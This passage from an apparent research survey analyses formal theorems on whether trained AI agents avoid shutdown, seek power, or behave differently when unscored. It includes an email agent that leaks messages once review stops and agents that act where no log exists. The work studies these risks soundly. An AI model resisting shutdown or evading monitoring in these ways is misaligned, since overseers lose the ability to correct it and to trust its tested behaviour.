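Below the threshold, the swap can fail to stop the agent from shutting down. Suppose γ = 0.9, shutdown is worth 10, the first loop state is worth 9.9, and everything else is worth nothing. Shutting down earns 10 and revisiting earns about 9.4. After the swap, shutting down earns 9.9 and revisiting about 9.5, so the agent still shuts down.

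The other four states in the loop are also recurrent, but the agent reaches each of them a little later, so each needs a slightly higher discount factor to qualify. The table shows how the guarantee grows. Its last row adds a lamp that switches on or off each time the agent completes a circuit. A state now includes the agent's position and whether the lamp is on, so the loop has ten states and the agent returns to each every ten steps.

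| Discount factor | Visit count of first loop state | Qualifying states | Share of goals that avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | no guarantee |
| 0.905 | 1.04 | 1 | at least 1/2 |
| 0.915 | 1.25 | 3 | at least 3/4 |
| 0.95 | 2.79 | 5 | at least 5/6 |
| 0.95, with lamp | 1.57 | 9 | at least 9/10 |

The lamp raises the guarantee from five-sixths to nine-tenths, although it gives the agent nothing new to do. The guarantee rises because the lamp makes more goals possible, since a goal can now reward being at a certain point in the loop only when the lamp is on. The size of the bound therefore depends partly on how finely the modeller divides the world into states, and the theorem does not include a rule for choosing that division.

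### From a count to a probability

The results so far are counts of goals, and they hold however training works, as long as the swapped goals stay in G_T. To conclude that an agent will *probably* avoid shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from G_T. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, treats this assumption as a separate premise and rejects it as implausible for current systems.

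"Equally likely" has no clear meaning if a reward can be any number from zero upwards, because there is no uniform distribution over an unlimited range. Thorstad suggests capping the rewards and rounding them, which leaves a finite list of goals.

The argument can manage with something weaker than equal weights. It is enough if each swapped goal is at least as likely as the goal it came from, and it does not matter how probability is spread between one orbit and another. More generally, suppose that training makes each swapped goal at least c times as likely as the original. Every goal that favours shutdown then has n counterparts that avoid it, each with at least c times its probability, and no two goals share a counterpart. So, leaving out ties,

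P(agent avoids shutdown) ≥ cn / (1 + cn)

With nine qualifying states and c = 1, the guaranteed minimum probability is 90%. If the swapped goals can be up to a hundred times less likely than the originals, it falls to about 8%. The true probability could still be much higher, but the theorem would not show that it is. The main thing to find out about a real training process is therefore how likely a goal is relative to its swapped version.

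### The assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar list six assumptions that they would like others to relax or test.

- The agent learns a goal. This lets the proof replace the network with a reward function. The network need not store such a function anywhere, provided that its behaviour is optimal for one.
- Training picks the goal at random from G_T. The count does not use this assumption, but the probability does.
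- There are finitely many states and actions. Each orbit is then a finite list of goals that we can count.
- No reward is negative. Without this, the journey could cost more than the recurrent state is worth. In the five-state loop at γ = 0.95, suppose a goal gives 1 to shutdown, 0 to the first loop state and −1 to every other state on the route. After the swap, the visits to the first loop state earn about 2.8, but the rest of the route costs about 17.2, so the agent still shuts down.
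- The discount factor is high. This makes repeated visits worth more than the single payment for shutdown, and it determines how many states qualify.
- The agent cannot get from s_new to any state it visited in training. Every reward that the proof swaps then belongs to an unvisited state. The proof seems to need less than this, since it would be enough for the recurrent states in the swaps to be unvisited, whatever else the agent could reach.

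The set-up also assumes that the agent always knows what state it is in and that its goal depends only on states, not on how it reached them. The agent must act optimally in s_new. Krakovna and Kramar define their learning algorithm as one that produces an optimal policy on the training data, but such a policy can do anything in a state outside that data. The proof requires an agent that can work out, on its first visit to s_new, how to reach a loop ten steps away and stay in it.

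The agent is also certain of its goal. An agent that was unsure might treat a person's attempt to shut it down as evidence about what its goal should be. *The Veto Variable* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of agent and concludes that training determines which kind we get, and that optimisation does not force either.

The proof depends on the modelling choice to reward shutdown only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, a terminal state leads back to itself and gives its reward at every step. At γ = 0.95, shutdown would then have a visit count of 20, against 2.8 for the first loop state. Suppose a goal gives 1 to shutdown, 0.5 to the first loop state and 0 to every other state. Shutting down is worth 20 and revisiting is worth 1.4. After the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is still worth 10 and revisiting only 2.8, so the goal favours shutdown both times. Which model is better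 depends on what the learned goal is about. If an agent's goal is for the lights in a building to be off, and shutting itself down turns them off, they stay off afterwards, so it would be odd to count that only once.

The assumption about s_new restricts the theorem to large changes of situation. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, study small changes and get more reassuring results. They represent shutdown by a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave. Suppose every policy within ε of the best possible return reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best return does so in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead" by going to a state that closely resembles a safe state but that the agent can leave. Even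 a tiny change that creates such a state can turn an agent that shuts down into one that never does. The result assumes that we know the reward function the agent is pursuing, so it does not solve goal misgeneralisation.

### Rewards on unvisited states

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires every swapped goal to remain in the set under consideration, which here is G_T. Krakovna and Kramar take this to follow directly, because the rewards of unvisited states don't affect the rewards the agent received in training. They are right about the mouse that always found its cheese in the top-left corner, because none of its moves in training could lead to an unvisited state.

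In other environments, an action that the agent never tried in training may lead to an unvisited state. The assumption about s_new does not exclude this, because it only rules out travel from s_new back to the training states. What follows is our own reading of the proof; Krakovna and Kramar do not discuss this case.

Suppose that in training the agent stands in a hall where it can take the exit, which ends the episode, or go through a door into a workshop, where it will stay for good. It always takes the exit. Later someone puts it in a new room, where it can shut down or enter the same workshop. All six listed assumptions can hold here. With γ = 0.9, the workshop has a visit count of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so it qualifies, and the theorem implies that at least half of each orbit avoids shutdown, ties aside.

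Suppose a goal gives 5 to shutdown, 1 to the exit and 0 to the hall, the workshop and the new room. It fits the training behaviour because the exit earns 1 and the workshop earns nothing. In the new room, shutdown is optimal. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and the workshop, the agent in the new room goes to the workshop, as the proof requires. But in the hall, the door is now worth 50 and the exit is still worth 1, so taking the exit is no longer optimal and the swapped goal is not in G_T.

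The theorem's conclusion also fails in this orbit. There are twenty ways to assign 5, 1 and three zeros to the five states. Twelve of them make the exit an optimal choice in training, and all twelve give the workshop zero. Shutting down is better than avoiding shutdown under six of the twelve, and equally good under the other six.

The definition of G_T refers to the action with the "highest expected reward". In the example, this means the total expected return, compared across all available actions. The step is still invalid if it means only the next reward, because the workshop is the next state. The step is valid if we judge compatibility by visited states alone, comparing the agent's action only with alternatives whose consequences stay within S_train. This fits the paper's informal description of the set as the goals "consistent with the training rewards received by the agent". However,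 an agent with the swapped goal would then have to ignore the workshop when it is in the hall and head straight for it from the new room. That might describe an agent that learned about the workshop only after training, but it is an extra claim about the agent.

A simpler repair is to assume that the agent cannot get from any training state to the states whose rewards we swap. The theorem then holds on either reading. It would cover fewer cases, because an agent in a large environment leaves most of its possible actions untried, and some of those untried actions may lead to places it can also reach from s_new.

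### What the agent does instead

The theorem predicts that the agent will not choose the shutdown action in s_new. It does not predict which other action the agent will choose, because different goals in G_T favour different ones. The agent might loop forever, or it might finish a small job and shut down two steps later. Both count as avoiding shutdown, because the theorem covers only the choice in s_new.

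The model also contains no people, so nobody asks the agent to shut down and it cannot deceive or overpower anyone. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that this result and its predecessors concern avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, not acquiring power over people. To infer that an agent would seek such power, we would need to know what it has to do to stay on and how far its goal would lead it to go. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad adds that Krakovna and Kramar do not argue that situations like s_new are common, or that an agent's behaviour in them would be catastrophic.

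The theorem applies equally to other ways of ending the episode, such as the mouse eating the cheese. Suppose the mouse, trained only with cheese in the top-left corner, starts right next to a piece in the bottom-right corner. One move takes it to the cheese, and every other move lets it go on wandering. At γ = 0.9 all 24 other squares qualify, including the one it starts on. The theorem therefore applies with n = 24, and, ties aside, the mouse does better by not eating under at least 24 of every 25 compatible goals. If all compatible goals were equally likely, we should be at least 96% confident that a mouse trained to fetch cheese would refuse a piece right beside it. Anyone who doubts that conclusion needs a reason to trust the same assumption when the ending is a shutdown.

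## Other formal results on predicting an agent from its behaviour

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem gives a probability only if we add an assumption about which compatible goals training favours. Other researchers have studied what follows from an agent's behaviour without counting permuted goals. Most of their results show that little follows, and to get a prediction the researchers have to assume that we know the agent's goal, its options, or how far the situation has changed.

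### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions are consistent with unlimited data of a given kind. They study reward learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward function from demonstrations or comparisons. The same mathematics applies to inferring a trained agent's goal from its behaviour, provided the agent is optimal for some reward function. They define rewards on transitions, so R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′.

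Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for states that end the episode, and define a new reward function:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change, called potential shaping, leaves the optimal policies the same in every environment. Suppose a mouse lives in a corridor of three squares with cheese on the third. R₁ gives 1 for reaching the cheese, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 5 on the middle square and 0 on the other two. Under R₂ the mouse gains 4.5 for stepping from the first square to the middle and loses 4 for taking the cheese, as if it disliked cheese. But going straight to the cheese from the first square still gives a total of 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9, exactly as under R₁. Stepping back from the middle loses 5, so pacing back and forth gains nothing. An observer can't tell the two goals apart by watching the mouse, and doesn't need to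 if only its behaviour matters.

Other ambiguity matters as soon as the environment changes. Suppose a lever delivers cheese half the time and water half the time, and the mouse always pulls it in preference to a certain reward of 0.5. Three of the goals that fit are:

| Reward for cheese | Reward for water | Average in training | Value if the lever gives only cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
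| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −8 | 10 | 1 | −8 |

A mouse with the third goal stops pulling the lever once someone refits it to deliver only cheese. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any expected rewards assigned to the actions whose effects have changed, some reward function produces exactly those values in the new environment. In the old environment, that function is indistinguishable from the original, even to an observer who knows the expected return of every action. The result requires rewards that depend on where the agent ends up, rather than only on the current state and the action.

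A third theorem covers states that an optimal agent never visits. Rewards there can be almost anything, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to leave the visited states. The swapped goal in the previous section's workshop example breaks this condition, because it makes the door worth 50 and the exit only 1. It would fit the agent's training only if it also included a penalty of at least 49 for going through the door from the hall. A goal can include that penalty if it attaches rewards to transitions, but not if it attaches them only to states, as in Krakovna and Kramar's model.

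Optimal behaviour is especially uninformative because it shows which action is best but not by how much. An agent that makes mistakes according to a known formula reveals more. Under one standard formula, an agent that picks the better of two actions 73% of the time values it about 1 unit more than the other. This inference only works if the formula is right. Data from several environments can also remove some of the ambiguity.

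These theorems give the set of goals that remain possible, but they do not predict what an agent will do. Skalse and colleagues note that if the agent can reach very different states in the new environment, the reward an algorithm has learned will depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias.

### Two goals with the same optimal policies

Lemma 1 of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes a similar point about what training can produce. It compares the training objective U with another goal, Ũ, under two conditions:

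1. In every training environment, U and Ũ have the same set of optimal policies.
2. In some other environment, every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by U.

If the training process may return any agent that is optimal for U throughout training, it may return one that competently pursues Ũ in new environments. This is because an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere is also optimal for U in training.

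The paper's example is a model that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer labels the training examples, and every label is right. The goals "label the code by whether it is correct" and "label the code as the engineer would" then have the same optimal policies in training, so even perfect feedback does not rule out the second goal. A model with that goal will label code correct if its flaw is too subtle for the engineer to notice, even if the model has found the flaw.

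The lemma supports only a possibility, because it assumes that training has no bias towards any of the optimal agents. A real algorithm has an inductive bias and might produce the honest model every time. The paper reaches a firm prediction for a different case, in which the engineer makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to anticipate. Every fully capable model will then reproduce those mistakes. In this case the training feedback distinguishes the two goals and rewards the wrong one, so the fault lies in the training reward.

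### Episodes that nobody scores

The usual way to resolve this kind of ambiguity is to make training more varied, for example by moving the mouse's cheese around. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, accept that this works in the classic cases of goal misgeneralisation but argue that for one pair of policies the necessary data cannot exist.

An episode counts as observed, or scored, if what happens in it feeds into a training update, an evaluation result or a decision about deployment. One policy might obey a norm in all episodes, while another obeys it only when it estimates that the episode is scored. An email agent with the second policy might forward no private messages while someone reviews its traffic, then forward a few to rescue a stalled negotiation once the review stops. If the two policies behave identically in every scored episode, the training objective gives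 them the same value and every update is the same. Training gives no signal about the remaining episodes, so inductive bias alone determines how the agent behaves in them.

Developers could stage episodes that look unscored. Baum and colleagues reply that staged episodes are still scored, so a policy that obeys conditionally can rely on whatever features still distinguish them from episodes that really are unscored. The same reply applies however many further rounds of staging developers add. The problem arises in practice only if it is also true that some deployed episodes go unscored and that the agent can predict which ones better than chance.

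The argument is weaker against random checks. Suppose a developer keeps complete logs of all deployed episodes and later draws 1% of them at random to score. The agent cannot tell from an episode whether the developer will draw it, because the draw has not happened yet. If the agent breaks the norm in a tenth of its deployed episodes, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 100 violations. Baum and colleagues say that whatever marks an interaction as logged becomes a cue for the agent. That is a good objection to logging only some episodes, but it doesn't apply to a later draw from complete logs. Two of their other points still apply. Agents choose their own tools and channels, so they may act where there is no log, and reviewers can only count violations they recognise.

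These results do not predict which policy training will produce. A bias towards simplicity favours the policy that always obeys, since it never has to detect whether it is being scored. A bias towards reusing abilities from earlier training favours the policy that obeys only when it is scored. The formal argument therefore shows only that training could produce the conditional policy, but this still limits what a developer can conclude from good behaviour in tests.

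### A known goal and an unknown model of the world

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, start from much stronger assumptions. Their agent maximises expected utility, and the observer knows the utility function, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, and this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. They call such an agent grounded. The observer does not know the rest of the model, and two models that make the same predictions in training can make different ones in a new situation.

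Their worked example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40% of the patients in training are at level 1. At that level, A works for half the patients and B for all of them. The system is then deployed on patients who also take a second drug, which puts them all at level 1.

The observer cannot rule out either treatment as the system's choice, because the data show how the treatments work only for patients who were at level 1 without the drug. The other 60% may differ in ways nobody has measured, and the system's model could imply anything about how they would respond at level 1. Under that model, treatment B could succeed in 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment A in 20% to 80%. B's advantage over A could therefore be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points.

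With more overlap, the same calculation does yield a prediction. If 80% of the training patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates, B would succeed in at least 80% of all patients and A in at most 60%, so any grounded system would choose B. In this example, the prediction becomes possible once more than two-thirds of the training patients are at level 1. As that share approaches zero, the bounds widen until they exclude nothing. An observer who knows an agent's goal exactly may therefore still be unable to predict its choice in conditions that were very rare in training.

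Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. The table shows the lowest possible advantage of each treatment over the other on the 0-to-1 utility scale. A positive number would mean that the observer could rule out the other treatment.

| What the observer assumes | B over A | A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal, model correct in training | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Known goal, model slightly wrong in training | −0.55 | −0.88 |
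| Proxy goal, satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where treatment works | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Proxy goal, no known relation to the real one | −1 | −1 |

The last row describes goal misgeneralisation when we know nothing about the learned goal, and there the method gives no information. Likewise, if the agent learns that some part of the environment has changed but not how, no amount of behavioural data can rule out any decision. Training in several environments helps, because the agent's model then has to be right about all of them.

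These bounds usually give a range of possible behaviours, and occasionally a prediction. They fix the agent's goal and leave its beliefs uncertain, which makes them a useful counterpart to the shutdown theorem, where only the goal is uncertain. With a real system we would usually be unsure of both the goal and the beliefs.

### Random goals and the attraction of power

Philosophers have also examined instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) replaces the Markov decision process with a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to one of finitely many outcomes. A lottery is a probability distribution over those outcomes. An option gives an agent more power the more lotteries the agent can still bring about after taking it.

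The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities are drawn at random from a distribution that must treat all outcomes alike, give every region of possible utilities some probability, and almost never make the agent indifferent between all outcomes. If one option allows every lottery that a second option allows, plus some others, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends the set of available lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. These predictions need no information about the agent's goal, but they rarely apply because, as Tarsney acknowledges, most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Relabelling the outcomes, as in the permutation argument, makes more pairs of options comparable but gives weaker conclusions.

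Could a better definition of power rank every pair of options and still predict what such agents choose? Tarsney proves that it could not. With three outcomes, the proof uses these two options:

- *Veto.* The agent eliminates one outcome, and the other two each have probability 1/2.
- *Boost.* The agent picks one outcome to have probability 3/5, and the other two each have probability 1/5.

An easy-to-please agent has utilities of 1, 1 and 0. The veto guarantees it a utility of 1, while the boost gives it an expected utility of 4/5. A hard-to-please agent, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, gets an expected utility of 1/2 from the veto and 3/5 from the boost. The random distribution can make nearly all agents easy to please, or nearly all hard to please, and still meet all the conditions. So whichever option a definition ranks as more powerful, most agents choose the other under some permitted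 distribution.

Permutations don't help here, because both options treat the three outcomes in the same way. Every rearrangement of the utilities 1, 1 and 0 favours the veto, and every rearrangement of 1, 0 and 0 favours the boost. If the best outcome has utility 1, the worst 0 and the middle one x, the agent prefers the veto whenever x is above 1/3. We can calculate how often that happens only by assuming a particular distribution of goals. If the utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, it happens two-thirds of the time.

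The difficulty shrinks when one option offers absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option can be better than that for any expected-utility maximiser, however easy or hard to please. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, since a small change in the available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly. Tarsney concludes that convergence arguments are more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than agents in a world of many competing powers.

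Even so, an agent may not *try* to get it. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise leads to the worst outcome, which has a utility of 0. The attempt then has an expected utility of about p, so an agent that already expects a utility of 0.9 should not make it unless p is above about 0.9. Power in this sense also need not come at anyone's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza would each give way to any suggestion from the others, so all of them have absolute power over the toppings. Thorstad's complaint that the earlier theorems are not about power over people also applies to this definition.

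Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* draws a weaker conclusion from random goals. It considers an imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, for whom each way the world might turn out has a random degree of desirability. These degrees are independent of one another, and each is as likely to be above the average as below it by the same amount. If Sia faces a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, the chance that her desires favour the first is exactly one-half, even if the second would destroy her. Gallow therefore finds no general bias towards survival, resources or cognitive improvement.

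Gallow does find three biases. Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her present desires, and acts that give her more choices later. The first bias can be small. Suppose one of her three available acts leads to a single known outcome, the other two are even gambles between two outcomes each, and all five outcomes are different. If desirability follows a normal distribution, she picks the certain act about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias. This happens because a gamble's desirability is the average of its two outcomes' desirabilities, so it is less likely to be high enough to beat both other acts.

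The disagreement about survival is partly about how to model death. Tarsney assumes, as an idealisation, that a living agent could get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. Survival then leaves open every outcome that death does, and usually more. Gallow's one-off choice has no later decisions, so survival has no such advantage there. In a sequence of choices, survival can benefit from the bias towards options that leave more choices for later, but Gallow warns that surviving and keeping more choices coincide only in some decisions.

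Gallow also separates what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Most people could use a billion dollars, but few try to become billionaires, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. If Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would only delay the delivery. Gallow's results predict tendencies in the weak sense that some acts are more likely than others when we know nothing about Sia's desires. Neither author claims to have shown that a trained agent's desires resemble a random draw.

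### Small changes of setting

The theorem of Gunter and colleagues from the previous section is more reassuring. They proved that a near-optimal agent that shuts down in one environment will do so almost as quickly in a sufficiently similar one, unless it can play dead. They measure similarity by comparing states, and count two states as close if each action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close.

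This is a limited prediction. The theorem guarantees that some degree of similarity is enough, but it doesn't establish whether any realistic change would qualify. It also considers only the average number of steps until shutdown. If an environment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accidentally shutting the agent down at every step, the average is at most 1,000 steps, which passes the test even if the agent resists shutdown the whole time.

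A second theorem applies to a fixed policy, such as a language model, and doesn't require us to know its goal or even to assume that it has one. A state here includes the model's internal representation of its input, and an action is the next piece of text it produces. The model's output must not change too sharply when the representation changes a little. For small enough changes in the setting, the probability that the system eventually shuts down falls by less than

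k(1 + k) × (number of shutdown states) × (size of the change), where k = 1/(1 − λ)

In the simplest case, λ is the probability that the system keeps running for another step. With one shutdown state and a 10% chance of stopping at each step, λ is 0.9, k is 10 and the multiplier is 110. A change of size 0.001 then lowers the probability of shutdown by less than 0.11. If the chance of stopping is 1%, the multiplier is 10,100 and the same change gives a limit of about 10, which is no use because a probability cannot fall by more than 1. The guarantee is therefore weakest for systems that run for a long time.

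The measure of size is also a problem because it multiplies any shift in the representations by the number of states, which is enormous for a language model. Gunter and colleagues concede that their bounds may be too weak for any practical change, and they expect the problem to get worse as models improve. A more capable model is better at distinguishing tests from real use, so its representations of the two will be further apart. Developers can at least measure that distance directly to find out when the guarantee no longer applies.

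## Are all compatible goals equally likely?

We can use the shutdown theorem to predict a single agent's behaviour only if we accept Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that every compatible goal is equally likely. Alexander Turner, whose theorems they extended, is the best-known critic of this assumption.

### Turner's change of mind

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not usually produce agents that pursue reward. In the common algorithms, the training code uses the reward to calculate how strongly to adjust the network after each action. These adjustments shape how the agent makes decisions, but nothing in the calculation gives it the aim of getting more reward.

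Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each reward, the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen the link between seeing rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. It could press the button itself, but no past update has strengthened a tendency to do so. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually train the robot to press buttons instead.

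Turner answers the objection that training selects agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If reward comes only at a goal square, and that square holds the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms converge on a reward-maximising policy, but they require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which would soon destroy a real robot.

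By 2025 Turner had withdrawn one supporting argument, that an agent cannot learn to pursue reward early in training because it lacks the concept. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, which could then strengthen an existing tendency to seek reward. Turner came to think reward-seeking was more likely than it had seemed in 2022, but still denied that it follows from the nature of reinforcement learning.

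This undermines the speculative last step of the 2021 and 2022 papers, from theorems about reward functions to predictions about trained agents. It does not directly affect Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, because they permute the learned goal instead. But if reward only adjusts a network, it is also unclear why the trained network should behave optimally for *any* reward function, let alone for one that training picked from a list with equal probability.

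### The exchange of 2023

Turner pressed this doubt in the comments when Krakovna and Kramar posted their result online in 2023. His example was an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay in a five-by-five region at the top right. Nearly all the reward functions that fit this training are arbitrary in other mazes. One might reward only the bottom-left square. Before seeing the agent in new mazes, Turner had guessed, roughly correctly, that it would tend to go to the top right and search harder for cheese once there, since both had coincided with reward during training.

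A rough calculation shows that equal weighting predicts badly here. Suppose a new maze has 625 squares, 25 of them in the top-right region, and the square with the highest reward is equally likely to be any of them. The agent then has a 4% chance of heading for that region. Under equal weighting, rewards in different mazes are independent, so the chance that it does so in ten new mazes in a row is 0.04¹⁰, or about one in a hundred trillion. A hypothesis that gives a 60% chance in each maze gives the whole run a probability of 0.6%, which is still low but more than a hundred billion times higher than under equal weighting.

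Krakovna agreed that the compatible set does not predict how a network will generalise; the claim was only that it predicts power-seeking. Krakovna added that the "motivations" in Turner's guess look like compatible goals in a broad sense, and that an agent with them would probably also do better by staying switched on.

Turner had mixed up Shah's two adjectives and accepted the first point, but meant to object that the assumptions are not *probable*. Turner expected capable agents with goals to converge to some extent on seeking power, but did not think this theorem gave a valid argument for it.

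A model can be wrong about details and right about a broad tendency. Physicists who treat the molecules of a gas as moving at random will misplace every molecule but still get the pressure right, because the errors cancel out. The agent's errors in the maze do not cancel out, because they are all biased towards features that accompanied reward. Goals built from such features might favour shutdown more or less often than arbitrary goals do, and the theorem does not establish which. Krakovna's reply therefore defends the form of the argument, but the 90% or 96% figures still depend on weights that fail when we test them.

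The alignment researcher Daniel Filan defended the theorem against another part of Turner's criticism, that networks probably do not contain a reward function that they maximise. Filan replied that a policy can be optimal for a reward function even if no part of the network computes that function. A ball's momentum obeys the conservation law even if a label on the ball gives the wrong figure. Similarly, an agent's behaviour may fit some reward function even if its "critic", the component that estimates future reward, disagrees with what the agent does. Krakovna agreed that the proof does not need an internal representation of the reward function and offered to reword the assumption.

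Filan is right about the proof, but the reply makes equal weighting harder to defend. If a reward function is only an observer's description, then training produces behaviour and the observer describes it afterwards, so training never draws a reward function from a list. We could just as well count policies. If the agent has two available actions in the new room, half of all possible policies choose shutdown there, however many states lie beyond the other door. Counting goals instead gives at most one-tenth when there are nine qualifying states. Turner made the related point that we can nearly always find a reward function that fits an agent's behaviour after the fact, but we want to predict that behaviour beforehand.

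### New states that resemble old ones

In two papers released in June 2026, David Thorstad offers other objections to predicting how agents will behave by counting compatible goals. In the one on the shutdown problem, he asks the reader to imagine coming across an unattended pet albino snake. Most people would walk away, and the number of other things they could do, such as stealing the snake, killing it or frightening children with it, hardly affects that. But if an agent's goal were drawn at random from the compatible set, its chance of walking away would be at most one-half, because each goal that favours walking away can be paired with an equally likely one that favours theft. The chance would fall as the number of options grew. This would hold even if the agent had learned to leave goats and garden snakes alone.

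The theorem requires the states reachable from the new situation to be different from those in training, but they can still be very similar. An albino snake and a garden snake are separate states, and in the theorem's model they are as unrelated as any other two. Trained networks respond to features that many states share, so what they learn about one snake affects how they act towards another. Thorstad disputes the assumption needed to draw practical conclusions from the count, not the proof itself.

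A small example shows how much shared features can matter. Suppose a goal consists of two weights, *c* for shutting down when asked and *p* for each unit of work. Before training, each weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a new room, shutting down earns *c* and carrying on earns 2.8*p*. Training may have included a different room, where carrying on earned only 2*p*.

| Behaviour in the earlier room | Compatible goals that favour shutdown in the new room |
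|---|---|
| No such room in training | 18% |
| Agent shut down | 71% |
| Agent carried on | 0% |

The theorem does not apply to goals of this kind. Swapping the rewards of two unvisited states usually gives a reward function that no choice of *c* and *p* can express, so the swapped goal falls outside the set.

The last row of the table makes Thorstad's objection less reassuring. Experience of similar states does constrain the agent, but it can favour the wrong action. If an agent has earned reward for finishing tasks and has hardly ever met a request to stop, its experience may favour carrying on. Thorstad allows that training may include too little experience of shutdown requests and is open to adding more. But this worry is based on what training contains, whereas the theorem assumes that training gives no information about the new states.

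### Dreamland

The second paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), revises the 2024 working paper and argues mainly against the 2021 theorem of Turner and colleagues. Thorstad replaces the theorem's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network.

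Suppose an agent cares only about where it finally settles, and it can settle in shutdown or in any of five other states. If all six rewards are different, shutdown has the highest reward in one-sixth of each orbit, so the other five-sixths favours staying on. If shutdown is replaced with 95 states in which the agent counts sheep, one of those 95 has the highest reward in 95% of each orbit. The theorem that predicted resistance to shutdown in the first case therefore predicts in the second that most agents will count sheep forever.

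Thorstad uses this to pose a dilemma for defenders of the theorem. If they accept the prediction, the danger is easy to remedy by building a Dreamland and teaching agents about it. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, they abandon the way of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

The second answer is surely right. If the 95 states always have the same reward, they are effectively one option, and Dreamland's share falls back to one-sixth. That share depends on how independently the learned goal values different states. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem has the same weakness, as the lamp example showed. The effect is even odder in their version, because if Dreamland exists alongside ordinary shutdown, an agent that goes there counts as avoiding shutdown. Each extra sheep-counting state then raises the guaranteed share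 of goals that avoid shutdown, while making it more likely that the agent ends up doing something harmless.

Defenders can reasonably reply that states of the outside world differ in ways that training has made important, such as whether a document is finished or a coin collected, while the sheep-counting states do not. We might therefore expect agents to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland. I think this is a good argument, but it depends on which features training teaches an agent to care about, not on the number of states. The theorem remains true in Dreamland, and Thorstad uses it to derive the absurd result.

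### Values that could easily have been different

Thorstad also asks why it matters what an agent would do with permuted goals. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It will shut down, even though most permutations of its values would make it do otherwise. The obvious reply is that slightly different training could easily have given the agent one of those other permutations, so if we train many agents, we should expect most of them to resist shutdown.

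Rearranging an agent's values may produce goals that the agent could not easily have had. For example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values gives someone who likes robbery and hates helping, but it would take much more than a small change in upbringing to produce that person. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to arrange the four values, and a crime gets the highest value in 18 of them, but this doesn't mean that Thorstad had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal.

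The example is a little unfair to the theorem, since almost everyone's upbringing teaches them a lot about robbery, and the theorem concerns choices that training is supposed not to have covered. If someone has never tasted mango or papaya, it is quite plausible that their preference between the two could easily have gone the other way. So the more differently training bears on the two states in a swap, the stronger the objection is. Shutdown is an awkward case for the theorem because switching off is unlike almost anything else an agent can do, and language models have been trained on a great deal of text about it.

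An observer's ignorance could also justify permutations, without any claim about how training works. Tarsney defends treating all outcomes alike as a way of expressing that we know nothing about the agent's goals except that it has some. That is a fair starting point for an observer who finds an agent of unknown origin. But developers know what data and rewards they used and have watched the agent behave, so they have reasons to treat some outcomes differently.

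Tarsney also uses the result to support a weaker claim than a forecast. If most possible goals favour some behaviour, and it is hard to be sure what goals training has instilled, then developers should not be *extremely* confident before deployment that they have removed that behaviour. This is easier to defend than the claim that a particular agent will probably resist shutdown. But it assumes that alignment is hard to verify, and Tarsney is undecided about whether it is.

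### The general case against counting

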